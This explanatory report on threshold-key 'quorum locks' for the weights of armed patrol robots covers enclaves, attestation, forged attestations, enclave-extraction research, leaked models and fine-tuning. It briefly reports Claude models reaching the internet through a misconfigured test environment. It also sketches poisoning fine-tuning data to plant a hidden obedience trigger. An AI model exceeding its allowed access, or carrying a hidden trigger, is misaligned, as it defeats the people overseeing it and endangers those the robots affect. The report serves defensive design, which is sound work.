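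For signatures, the holders can avoid generating a key jointly. Each holder makes an ordinary key pair, and the robot's chip stores all seven public keys and accepts firmware that carries five valid signatures. In 1979, Shamir described requiring three signatures as the standard way for a company to approve cheques. There is no dealer, no holder can influence another's key, and the signatures show who approved the firmware. But the chip has to store more keys and count signatures, and replacing a holder means changing the list of keys in every robot.

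This works directly only for signing, because a chip can count signatures but cannot decrypt a file by counting them. The nearest equivalent for encryption is for the engineer who encrypts the weights to split the data key with Shamir's method and encrypt each share with a different holder's public key. This makes the engineer the dealer, which adds little risk for the first model, since he already had the readable weights, but someone has to deal shares again for every new model. With a joint public key, a new supplier can encrypt a new model without handling any shares, although he still knows that model's data key.

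### Which keys can start without a dealer

There is no finished standard for creating a key that nobody ever holds in full. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many of the cryptographic standards used worldwide, published its first report on threshold schemes in March 2019. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs. The call aims to gather reference material that experts can examine in public, and any recommendations would come later. Each submission must include a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. Submitters must prove that a threshold scheme withstands participants who actively cheat, and must at least give technical arguments about adaptive corruption.

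Teams must first submit a preview. NIST has collected 60 of them in three rounds, the last with talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026, and will set deadlines for the full packages only after that round. By NIST's categories, 40 previews include signing, 17 include key generation and only seven include public-key encryption, the part a lock on weights needs. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* describes how a threshold scheme should be interchangeable with the ordinary one, so that, for instance, standard software can verify a quorum's signature. A robot's chip would then need no special design to accept that signature.

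The type of key decides how hard a dealerless start is.

| Type of key | Start without a dealer |
|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve and other keys based on powers of a generator | Well studied and in commercial use, because the holders' secrets simply add up |
| RSA | Possible but harder, because the holders must jointly produce a number whose prime factors none of them knows |
| Lattice-based, designed to resist quantum computers | Several proposals before NIST, none yet standard |
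| Hash-based signatures | NIST asked for it, but neither hash-based preview lists key generation |

An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can work out the private key. *Efficient generation of shared RSA keys* (Boneh and Franklin, 2001) showed how a group can create such a product without any member learning the factors, with each member ending up with a share that allows threshold decryption. Earlier threshold RSA signature schemes needed a trusted dealer and primes of a special kind. *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* (Damgård, 2000) removed both requirements without making the scheme slower.

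Elliptic-curve keys are the obvious choice today, but Brandão and Peralta class them, like RSA, as vulnerable to quantum computers. An enemy who copied a robot's storage now could wait for such a computer, use it to recover the quorum's private key from its public key, and then decrypt the data key. Lattice-based keys should prevent this. One of the previews, TORTL, covers joint generation of elliptic-curve and lattice keys, and its team has told NIST that patents may apply.

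NIST's computer security guidelines do not cover national-security information in federal systems, so an army's lock would probably need approval from another agency. A police force's lock might not.

### What a perfect ceremony leaves open

Software can generate threshold keys correctly and still keep all the shares in one place. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presents two packages that let several parties, such as hospitals, analyse data together under a key that no single party holds. In the published examples, all the parties run inside one program on one computer, where one party's code can reach the others' shares. Narasimhan acknowledges this and explains that the parties are separate only when each controls its own process and keeps its own share there. He also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. These choices are reasonable for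 a demonstration, but an inspector checking a quorum lock that used the same software would have to find out where each share was stored.

Seven separate devices may still have a common weakness. If one supplier made them all, it could have built them to leak their shares, and any five shares would give it the whole key. A predictable random number generator is harder to notice, since the commitments, checks and public key all look normal. If the devices also used it to encrypt their messages to each other, someone who had recorded the ceremony could work out five shares, enough for the whole key, if just five devices were predictable. Holders can add their own randomness, such as 100 rolls of a die, which supply about 258 bits, but they must trust the device to use it.

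Buying the devices from different suppliers is the more reliable precaution. If seven devices come from four suppliers, with no more than two from any one, no supplier provides devices to the three holders needed to block the system, let alone the five needed to unlock it. An inspector also has to trace the parts, because the ceremony cannot show whether the suppliers bought the same chip from the same factory.

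Creating the key properly also does not show who had the weights before the engineers encrypted them. Even if the holders generate the key flawlessly on camera, someone could already have an unencrypted copy.

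## Releasing the key and running the model

The seven holders now have a public key that anyone can use to lock data, and a private key that exists only as shares. The patrol robots' model goes from a readable file to a running machine in seven steps:

1. An engineer generates a fresh 256-bit data key at random and encrypts the 100 GB of weights with it.
2. He encrypts the data key with the quorum's public key, stores the result beside the encrypted weights and erases his own copy of the data key.
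3. The enclave in each robot starts up, creates a temporary key pair and asks for release. The request states the hash of the model, the measurement of the firmware (a hash of the code that the chip started), the list of robots, the purpose and the expiry date.
4. Each holder checks the request and the attestation that comes with it.
5. A holder who agrees computes a partial decryption from his share and encrypts it with the enclave's temporary public key, so that nobody can read it on the way.
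6. With five partial decryptions, the enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights, checks their hash and starts the model.
7. When the lease expires, the enclave erases the data key and the readable weights.

Engineers call step 2 wrapping the data key. It needs no permission, but the locked file is useless until five holders release it.

The encryption in step 1 should also detect changes, since an owner who cannot read the weights might still alter them. Giving each robot its own data key would add little security, because every copy decrypts to the same model and a thief needs only one of the keys to get it.

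### What the request has to specify

Each item in the request prevents a different misuse.

| Item | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Model hash | Lock a different model with the public key and have the holders release it unseen |
| Firmware measurement | Run altered software that copies the data key or ignores the expiry date |
| Device list | Unlock a second, undeclared fleet |
| Purpose | Obtain approval for border patrols and send the robots to the capital |
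| Expiry date | Use one approval for ever |

The enclave can enforce every item except the purpose, which no chip can check. Stating the purpose still helps because, before they renew, the holders can compare it with what the robots did.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the model's weights once at start-up and includes the hash in its signed statements, so anyone who knows the right hash can confirm which model ran. But software can check one file and load another. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this by replacing a model file just after the software had verified it. All 180 of the program's answers changed when it reread the file from disk, and none changed when it used the copy it had already verified in memory. A read-only disk also solved the problem.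 The firmware that the holders approve therefore has to use the same bytes it checked.

If the key's expiry depends on the robot's clock, the owner could keep the key from expiring by setting the clock back every month. The enclave can instead count the time since it received the key and erase the key after 30 days. If the robot loses power, the enclave loses both the count and the key, and the robot must request the key again. This is inconvenient for a robot whose battery is changed every day.

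One solution is for the holders to approve the lease once and let their devices answer any listed robot that restarts before the expiry date. Expiry then depends on the clocks in the holders' devices. If each of the 2,000 robots restarted daily, five devices would send 10,000 short replies a day, which takes very little computing. But the devices would have to stay online, where attackers can reach them, and a robot that restarted without a network connection would not run.

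### Checking the machine before answering

A key holder cannot see inside a robot, so he relies on attestation, which also shows whether the enclave comes from a legitimate manufacturer. Makers of processors and AI chips already sell the necessary hardware. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), running a finished model in an enclave is easier than training one there, partly because enclaves make debugging harder.

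Li and colleagues built a working version for two parties. A model owner has a private add-on to a public language model, a client has confidential text, and neither trusts the company whose computer they use. Each connects to the enclave separately and sends a fresh random number, which the enclave must include in its signed statement so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The statement also covers the connection's public key. Without this, an impostor could present a genuine enclave's statement and receive the secret. The owner sends the key that decrypts the add-on, and the client sends the text, only after these checks.

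The two parties accepted all three normal starts and refused two others in which the experimenters had altered the program or its start-up settings. They refused before sending anything, even though the altered program still reported its old name. But the cloud computer's security software was out of date, so a strict policy would have rejected the genuine system every time, and the experimenters made an exception for this one defect. Key holders would face the same pressure to make exceptions if a government told them it needed the robots immediately.

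The protected service took 0.94% longer than running the same model directly. The model ran inside the enclave in both cases, so this figure excludes any slowdown from the enclave itself. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the secret add-on was about 51 MB, nearly 2,000 times smaller than the robots' weights.

Attestation itself takes little time or data. Each connection took 0.14 seconds to set up and exchanged about 94 KB. At that rate, a holder's device could check all 2,000 robots one after another in under five minutes, exchanging less than 200 MB.

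In this design, the model owner alone decides whether to release the weights, so it is not a quorum lock. One party also has sole control in a demonstration in Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, in which a "custodian" sends a small medical-imaging model to an enclave on a borrower's computer. The enclave needs permission from the custodian's server before every use, so the custodian can stop the model by turning the server off. Either system could become a quorum lock if the key came from five partial decryptions instead of one company's server.

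### Decrypting with shares 1 and 6

The three-holder example used to create a key also shows how a quorum uses the key. It works with powers of 2 modulo 23. The public key is 16, and any two holders form a quorum. Holder 1 has the share 1, and holder 3 has the share 6. The number 3 stands for the data key.

To encrypt it, the engineer picks a random exponent, say 6. He computes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. He raises the public key to the same power, and 16⁶ leaves 4. He hides the message by multiplying it by this 4, the mask, which gives 3 × 4 = 12. He publishes the pair (18, 12) and discards the 6.

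Anyone who recovers the mask can divide it out. The public key is 2⁴, so the mask 16⁶ is the same as 18⁴, and a person with the private key, 4, could compute it at once. The two holders can compute it without that key:

1. Holder 1 raises 18 to the power of his share, 1, and gets 18.
2. Holder 3 raises 18 to the power of his share, 6, and gets 8.
3. The enclave raises each result to the interpolation weight for that holder, 7 and 5 (these have nothing to do with the model's weights). 18⁷ leaves 6, and 8⁵ leaves 16.
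4. It multiplies them. 6 × 16 = 96, which leaves 4, the mask.
5. It divides. 12 ÷ 4 = 3, the data key.

The mask equals the private key here only by coincidence. If the engineer had picked 5 instead of 6, the mask would have been 6. Any other pair of holders would also recover the mask. For example, holder 2, whose share is 9, would return 12, and holder 3 would return 8. Combining these values using the pair's interpolation weights, 3 and 9, again gives 4.

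Nobody ever assembled the private key. The shares stayed on the holders' devices, and the enclave obtained only the mask for this one ciphertext, so it would have to send the holders a new request to decrypt another. A single partial result doesn't reveal the mask, because holder 3's 8 is consistent with any mask until a second holder answers. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the general method as four operations: setting up the keys, encrypting, computing partial decryptions and combining enough of them. Real systems use numbers of about 256 bits and usually hash the mask to make a symmetric key, which then decrypts the data key.

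A holder can sabotage the release by returning a wrong number. If holder 3 sent 9 instead of 8, the enclave would compute a mask of 2 and a wrong data key of 6, and the weights would not decrypt. The enclave could detect the failure but not identify the holder responsible. The usual remedy is for each holder to attach a proof that he used his real share, without revealing it. In a five-of-seven system where all seven answer, the enclave could also try all 21 groups of five, and it would succeed even if two holders had lied.

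### Rebuilding the whole key in an enclave

Some systems split the key but rebuild it when they need it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that runs AI models for customers and lets others check the results. The service encrypts each request and answer with a single public key and divides the private key among n servers, any t of which can rebuild it. If someone disputes an answer, a committee reruns the request inside enclaves. Each server checks the enclave's attestation and sends the enclave a key share. The enclave rebuilds the whole private key in memory, decrypts the request, reruns the model and wipes the key.

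If an attacker breaks into one enclave during those moments, he gets the private key and can read everything encrypted with it without asking the servers again. EigenAI limits the damage by replacing the key periodically, and the servers will not rebuild a retired key. An attacker who already has a key can still read any messages from the same period that he has copied. The design protects customers' requests and answers but does not lock the weights.

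With threshold decryption, an attacker who broke into a robot's enclave would get the current model's data key but not the quorum's private key. The data key opens the weights on all 2,000 robots, so for the current model this is as bad as losing the private key. But the next model's data key would still be safe, so the holders could move the fleet to that model without first creating a new quorum key. If the enclave had rebuilt the whole private key, the attacker could also unlock every future model that engineers wrapped with it.

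### Decrypting the weights on their way into the chip

After the key is released, the robot has to use the weights without leaving them in memory that the owner can read. This is difficult in small devices, where the main processor and the AI accelerator often share memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) reports using an administrator account on a commercial board to recover every byte of three small models from shared memory. It proposes placing a small decryption engine between the memory and the accelerator. The weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and the engine decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as they enter the accelerator's own memory, which the main processor cannot read.

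This can be fast because the engine can start work before the data arrives. It encrypts a counter based on the memory address to produce a mask, and when the ciphertext arrives, it combines the two. On the three machines Naskar measured, computing the mask in software took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 39 to 72. Nobody has built the chip, but from measurements and a simplified model he projects a speed of 22.1 GB per second out of a possible 22.4, an overhead of 1.6%.

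Reading all 100 GB of the robots' weights for every 50-millisecond decision would require about 2,000 GB per second, 89 times the rate Naskar planned for. Scaling up his size and power estimates gives about 3.6 square millimetres of silicon and 8 watts, which a large robot could probably accommodate.

Two gaps matter more for a quorum lock. The engine encrypts the weights but does not detect changes to them, so someone who can write to memory could corrupt an armed machine's model without triggering an alarm. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close. The published formula also produces one counter value for each 64-byte block, but the cipher covers only 16 bytes per value. A real chip would need a separate value for each 16-byte piece, because reusing a value repeats the encryption mask, which can reveal patterns in the weights.

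The design also has no quorum and no lease. The developer encrypts the model's key for one device and one application, and the resulting package works on that device indefinitely. In a quorum lock, the enclave would pass the key straight to the decryption engine after the holders released it, and would never store such a package.

### What it costs never to decrypt

A designer who does not trust enclaves can try to run the model without decrypting its weights. Besides homomorphic encryption, the main method is secure multiparty computation, in which several computers each hold a random-looking share of the data and exchange messages to calculate the answer together. Each key holder's computer could store a share of the weights, and the computers could compute each decision jointly, so that no single machine ever held the whole model.

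*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use one or both of these methods. The largest model any of them ran had 13 billion parameters. For a model of about 70 billion, roughly the size of the robots' model, the paper projects minutes to hours of computing for each token (a word or part of a word) and terabytes of communication for a one-time set-up. These estimates are rough because the published results are hard to compare. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems used the same test under the same assumptions.

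Many faster results do not apply to a quorum lock, because they encrypt the user's text but leave the weights readable. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input on one H100, a data-centre AI chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Both ran a model with 8 billion parameters, and the server held its weights in plaintext.

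Hiding the weights too would be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Even at 25.3 seconds per decision, the computation would be about 250 times too slow for a robot that had to make ten decisions a second, and it would need eight data-centre chips.

Computing on encrypted data works for small statistical models. The threshold version of Narasimhan's software produced fitted coefficients that matched an ordinary calculation to within two parts in a trillion. But every party had to contribute to each decryption, so one absent key holder would block it. For a moving robot, the only practical choice today is to decrypt the weights inside protected hardware, even though an attacker with physical access may be able to extract them.

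### When holders approve something they did not see

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. In a public notice five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The money was in a wallet that required approval from several people, and they approved the transaction. According to Bybit, the attackers had tampered with the signing interface so that it displayed the correct address while the signers approved a change to the program that controlled the wallet. Safe, which supplied the interface, traced the attack to a compromised computer belonging to one of its developers.

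Several people had approved the transaction, but they all relied on the same software to see what it was, so the attackers did not have to break the cryptography or bribe anyone. Five holders of a robot key would be just as exposed if they all read the request on a page that the government supplied. The page might show 2,000 robots and 30 days while the actual request covered 10,000 robots and ten years.

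This problem is worse with decryption than with signing, because a digital signature covers a particular message, so anyone can later check what the signers approved. The 8 that holder 3 returned in the example contains no expiry date or device list, and would be the same whatever the request had specified. The terms are binding only because the holder's device reads them before it responds and the enclave's approved software follows them.

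Several precautions follow:

- The device that stores the share should read the request itself and show the terms on its own screen, so that a compromised office computer cannot change what the holder sees.
- The request should have a short fixed format with no free-form instructions, so that the holder can read all of it.
- Holders should compare a hash of the request by telephone or in person before they answer.
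- The devices should come from several suppliers, as at the key's creation, so that one compromised supplier cannot deceive five holders.

An attacker can also trick a holder into helping to open a model that the holder had refused to release. In the example's simple scheme, he can change a wrapped data key into a different-looking ciphertext that leads to the same key, which the holder might not recognize. Designers prevent this with an encryption scheme that binds a label, such as the model hash, to the wrapped key. The holders' devices then reject any ciphertext that someone has altered or whose label does not match the request.

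### Threshold software that exposes the key

A quorum also fails if a software flaw lets one participant work out everyone's shares. In August 2023 the cryptocurrency security company Fireblocks disclosed a group of such flaws, called BitForge, in widely used methods for threshold signatures. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers and let someone who controlled a single participant recover the whole private key. The fixes were to add a missing check on the values participants send one another, and to stop using a key after certain kinds of failed signature. In the same month the security firm Verichains disclosed flaws called TSSHOCK, with the same effect, in other threshold-signing software. Developers fixed them by correcting how the software builds and checks its mathematical proofs.

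Such a flaw turns a five-of-seven rule into a one-of-seven rule. If each holder is independently 5% likely to be corrupt, the chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt is 30%, while the chance that at least five are is 0.0006%. The victims might not notice, because the key would still work normally.

The flaws affected software for ECDSA, Bitcoin's original signature type, which is unusually difficult to split among several people. The decryption in the worked example and threshold Schnorr signatures are both much simpler, so a designer who can choose should prefer them for both the weights and the firmware. Simpler software can still have faults. For instance, a holder's device might leak information about its share if it processes badly formed requests, so it should check that every number it receives is valid before using it.

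The holders can limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw by running programs that different teams wrote independently. If no more than two holders use the same program, a corrupt holder who exploited a flaw in it would have at most three shares, counting his own, which is two short of a quorum.

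## Where the weights exist in readable form

The key holders control only the encrypted copies of the patrol robots' model. The model is readable before anyone encrypts it, and it becomes readable again whenever somebody tests, adapts or runs it. Each readable copy works without the holders' agreement, so a designer has to find every such copy.

### From training to withdrawal

| Stage | Where the readable weights are | Who could copy them | What would narrow the gap |
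|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Memory of the training computers, and saved checkpoints | Engineers, administrators, the data-centre operator | Training in enclaves, two-person access to files |
| Evaluation | Testers' computers | Testers and their contractors | Letting testers question a copy they cannot download |
| Fine-tuning | Memory again, and a new set of checkpoints | The team that adapts the model | An enclave that encrypts the result before releasing it |
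| Compression | The original and a smaller working copy | Engineers, sometimes at the chip supplier | Compressing in the same enclave, straight after training |
| Updates | The new version before encryption, and every old one | The supplier | Encrypting at the source, checkable deletion of old versions |
| Field devices | Memory of each unlocked robot | The owner, repair crews, anyone who captures one | Enclaves, memory that goes blank when the case opens |
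| Backups | Disks and tapes at other sites | Storage staff | Backing up only ciphertext |
| Crash dumps | Files the system writes when a program fails | Support staff and software suppliers | Switching dumps off or encrypting them |

Training computers read and rewrite the weights at every step, so the weights stay readable in memory for weeks. The training program also saves checkpoints, complete copies that let it restart after a fault. A 60-day run that saved one every six hours would produce 240. Enclaves are hard to use during training because, as Google DeepMind noted, they make debugging harder, so protection depends mostly on restricting who can open the files. Limiting outbound bandwidth also helps, because a training cluster has little reason to send out large files.

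Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that weights are more exposed once a model goes into service. Training usually happens in a few tightly managed clusters, and the weights keep changing. A finished model stays the same and sits in memory for long periods, often on rented machines whose owners the developer cannot audit. This is a fair account of the risk from outside thieves, but the developer's own engineers probably have more opportunity to steal the weights during training, when handling checkpoints is part of their job.

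Some testers need the weights themselves, for instance to test how easily further training removes a model's safeguards. Others need only answers and can query a copy that the developer runs. Even then, the developer depends on the tester's precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic was reporting the models' behavior, not a theft of weights, but the same kind of barrier would protect a tester's copy of the weights.

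Compression makes a model fit on a smaller chip, usually by rounding its weights. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 would shrink 100 GB of weights to 25 GB. The compression program has to read every original weight, and it writes a second working model with a different hash. A rule that covers only the original file therefore doesn't protect this smaller copy, which is easier to steal.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclave technology, enclaves protect data in memory but not in storage or on networks, so ordinary software encryption has to cover any data sent there. If an enclave writes a checkpoint or backup in plaintext, anyone who can read the storage can copy the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, restricting access by role, and keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. A robot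 that has to work without a network must store its weights locally, so it cannot follow the last recommendation.

A crash dump from a computer running the robots' model could contain all the weights. When a program fails, the operating system may save the contents of its memory so that engineers can find the fault. These files are easy to forget because nobody creates them on purpose. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that Chinese hackers had obtained one of its signing keys, which they used to read US officials' email, from a crash dump. In March 2024 it added that it had not found a dump containing the key, so that explanation remains unproven, though a dump can expose a key in this way.

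Deletion is hard to check because a person who deletes a file can keep another copy. An inspector who knows a device's storage capacity can test that device by filling all of its storage with fresh random data, then sending a random number and asking for a hash of the number and the data together. A device that had kept the weights would not have room for all the data and could not answer. For a robot with 500 GB of storage, sending the data over a 1 Gbit/s link takes a little over an hour. The robot could keep the weights and still pass if it sent the data to another machine during the test, and the test cannot detect copies elsewhere.

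### Why one unlock can be permanent

The robots' model is 100 GB, so copying it over a 1 Gbit/s link takes about 13 minutes of a 30-day lease. The copy never expires. The key holders can stop all 2,000 robots by refusing the next renewal, but whoever made the copy can load it back into them if their chips accept that person's software.

A quorum over decryption therefore controls the first use of the model by anyone who has only the ciphertext. Its control over later uses depends on the enclave keeping the decrypted weights inside. If it does, the robots stop when the lease ends on the thirtieth day. But if the weights escape even once, whoever has them can run the model indefinitely, even though the key holders approved only 30 days.

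Limits on outbound traffic can lengthen the 800-second copying time. A limit of about 309 kbit/s would stretch it to a full 30-day lease. This might suit a building that has little reason to send data out, but a patrol robot has to transmit video. A 5 Mbit/s video stream could carry the weights out in about 44 hours, or a copy rounded to 4 bits in about 11. Because a thief can compress the weights first, a limit based on the original file size gives less protection than it appears to.

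Bandwidth limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so designers combine them with two-person access to the machines and files. Both controls also depend on whoever administers them. A ruler who owns the network can raise the limit and appoint both people.

### Leaks so far

In October 2022 the story-writing company NovelAI disclosed a break-in, and its image-generation models soon circulated online. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not recall them. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, about as many as the patrol robots' model. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on public sites, and the head of the French developer Mistral said it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models,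 leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

The Mistral copy came from someone the developer had chosen to trust, and the LLaMA copy apparently did too. An encryption lock on the files would not have stopped either leak, because the recipients were entitled to readable weights. Running the models in an enclave where the recipients could not read the weights might have stopped the leaks.

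Someone can also use a model without permission and without taking its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. If a ministry ran the robots' model on a server that answered requests over a network, anyone with a stolen password could use it, whatever the key holders had decided about the file.

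### What one leading developer promises

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls for the company's weights, including two-party authorization for access, restrictions on which programs staff computers can run, and early limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic expects the bandwidth limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who has otherwise deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out undetected.

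Two-party authorization sounds like a small quorum, but the company did not specify in its announcement whether it rests on a split key or a software rule. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and the company said it still had to improve protection against sophisticated insiders. States and insiders are the adversaries that matter most for a quorum lock, since the ruler controls a state and the engineers are insiders.

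*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, cites a RAND report for the view that robust protection of weights against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. This is a particular problem for a quorum lock, because the state whose help is needed may be the one the lock is meant to restrain.

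Anthropic has since published and updated a list of security goals. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October 2026 it reported a prototype in which its main work ran under what it called extreme security practices, and said it planned to deploy isolated systems for running models soon. The prototype tested how much the restrictions slowed the work and did not include equally strict physical security. Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres, which it said matters more as it builds more of its own. It built a separate prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Key holders could use something similar to confirm which model a force was running, though they could not use it to tell whether someone was running another copy elsewhere. Anthropic still says it "cannot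 assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### Getting secrets out of enclaves

After the holders release the key, the secrecy of the weights depends entirely on the enclave, and researchers broke several kinds of enclave in 2025 and 2026. Server processors encrypt an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that, in current designs, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory can therefore recognise repetitions and use them to work out secrets.

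In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) made such recordings for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, and extracted the key used to authenticate a machine's attestations from fully updated Intel machines. Engineers used to think the recordings needed about $170,000 of equipment. SecurityWeek reports that earlier attacks of this type, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only against an older generation of memory, so the newest processors had seemed safer.

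The table compares this with two other results from 2026.

| Work | What the attackers obtained | What they needed | Vendor's reply | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Intel attestation keys; a signing key from an AMD enclave | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope | None for current chips |
| Shen and Qin | The root secret behind attestations on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips | Control of the machine's software, no special equipment | AMD saw no need for action on the final step | Changes to future hardware |
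| Lin and colleagues | Language-model weights and cryptographic keys from a workstation graphics card | Permission to run an ordinary program on the card | Nvidia may update its security notice | Error correction makes the attack harder |

Stolen attestation keys are more dangerous to a quorum lock than a single stolen model would be. Before they answer a request, the five holders check a signed statement that a genuine enclave is running the approved firmware. An owner with a stolen attestation key can sign that statement for an ordinary computer. The holders' devices then accept the statement and send their partial decryptions, and the owner recovers the data key without bribing a holder or breaking the threshold cryptography. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of deception on commercial services. They passed the checks for Nvidia's protected mode by presenting an Nvidia attestation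 from a different computer, while their work ran with no protection.

SecurityWeek reports that both vendors published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Sakurai does not expect a hardware fix soon, and notes that Intel had already discontinued an earlier consumer design that resisted these attacks, partly because the design was slow.

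The AMD result comes from a different weakness. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from a secret fixed in the hardware, so that old, faulty firmware should not be able to pass as new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret by software alone and could then forge a valid report for any firmware version. AMD replied, correctly, that the attack depended on an earlier flaw that was already public. But that flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change on chips it has already sold, so the holders' devices should refuse requests from that generation of chips.

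Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUBreach* that one program on a shared graphics card could read the memory of the others, including the weights of a language model. They used a workstation card with error correction switched off. They found it switched off at two cloud providers too, since it can slow such cards by up to 10%. Nobody had yet demonstrated the attack on the stacked memory used in data-centre chips.

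According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's protected mode for data-centre chips covers the weights at all times, including in the chip's memory. Jain and colleagues add that this memory is protected by access control and that the weights in it are unencrypted, so someone who could probe it directly could read them. They do not report anyone doing so, and the memory is built into the chip's package, which makes it much harder to reach than a plug-in module. They also estimate that protected modes slow a model by 10% to 20% and that most models in service run without them.

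Attackers can also obtain weights without attacking attestation. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

The defences now coming into use try to establish where a machine is. Under Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the identity number of each processor it manages, and anyone checking an attestation can confirm that the chip is on the list. The check adds about five milliseconds. It stops a thief from passing off a machine in his garage as one in a guarded data centre, but Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. In the patrol-robot case, that organisation is the government. A list of the 2,000 approved chips would still stop an outsider with a forged report, but it would not protect against an owner who takes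 one of the approved robots apart.

The key holders could jointly guard a data centre, with staff from several institutions at the door and seals on the machines, but they cannot do this for a robot on patrol.

### Devices in the field

The attacks on attestation targeted server processors. Robots use different chips, but there is little reason to think those are more secure. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, write that attackers can extract models from apps and firmware at relatively low cost with existing tools. They propose scrambling a model so that only a user with the right key gets correct answers, and claim only that this makes copying harder. CloakLM, which shuffles weights in the memory of AI chips, is also meant only to make copying harder. It does not protect against someone who controls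 the host computer's operating system, as the robots' owner does.

Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, built an enclave for models on the Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for machines such as robots. Anyone who gains administrator access to the device can normally take the weights, but the enclave keeps the model encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor. The method ran about 22% slower than code rewritten by hand for the enclave. The test models were small image-recognition models, far below 100 GB. The threat model excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

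The design also works entirely offline, because the model's distributor burns a key into the chip while setting up the device. Vandenberghe and colleagues chose this for devices that start without a connection, and a commander would want it for the same reason. But a robot that always has its key needs nobody's approval to run, so this design cannot enforce a lease.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, such as footage from a city that the robots have not patrolled before. The program runs the model on an example, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights must be readable throughout, because methods that compute on encrypted weights are too slow even for running the model. The result is a new model that nobody has locked yet and that the old ciphertext and hash do not cover. A police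 force or an army would probably want to fine-tune often, because opponents change their tactics and engineers find faults.

The strictest rule is a quorum for every update. If replacing the model takes all seven holders, as suggested earlier, and the force updates weekly, about 16 of the 52 updates in a year would be late, given the 70% chance of reaching all seven at the first attempt. Holders would also have too little time to review each update properly and would approve whatever the summary described. If an update used 100,000 examples, spending 30 seconds on each would take a holder 833 hours, or about 20 working weeks.

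Alternatively, the holders can give a standing approval for a fixed training program, specifying its hash, the starting model, the data source, the number of runs and an expiry date. An enclave whose attestation matches then receives the key, trains the model and encrypts the result under the quorum's public key before anything leaves, so no engineer handles a readable copy. *PAL*M* (2026) covers attestation of operations on large generative models in Intel enclaves connected to Nvidia's H100 chips, though it too leaves physical attacks out of scope.

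A standing approval covers the training procedure but not the resulting model, because the training examples determine what the model learns. An official who controlled the data could add a few hundred examples in which the robots obey a particular phrase. The program's hash would be unchanged, the attestation would be genuine, and the enclave would produce a properly encrypted model with a hidden loyalty. Requiring a quorum for every update would catch this only if someone tested the model for it, since the key holders could not read the data either.

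Deciding on training and release separately works better than either rule alone. The holders can give standing approval for training, so that adapting the model exposes no weights, and still require all seven of them to agree before each new version goes to the robots. Engineers could train every week, while the holders released a new version every quarter after independent testers had examined it. On the same figures, only about one release a year would fail on the first attempt. An urgent repair would need an extra meeting.

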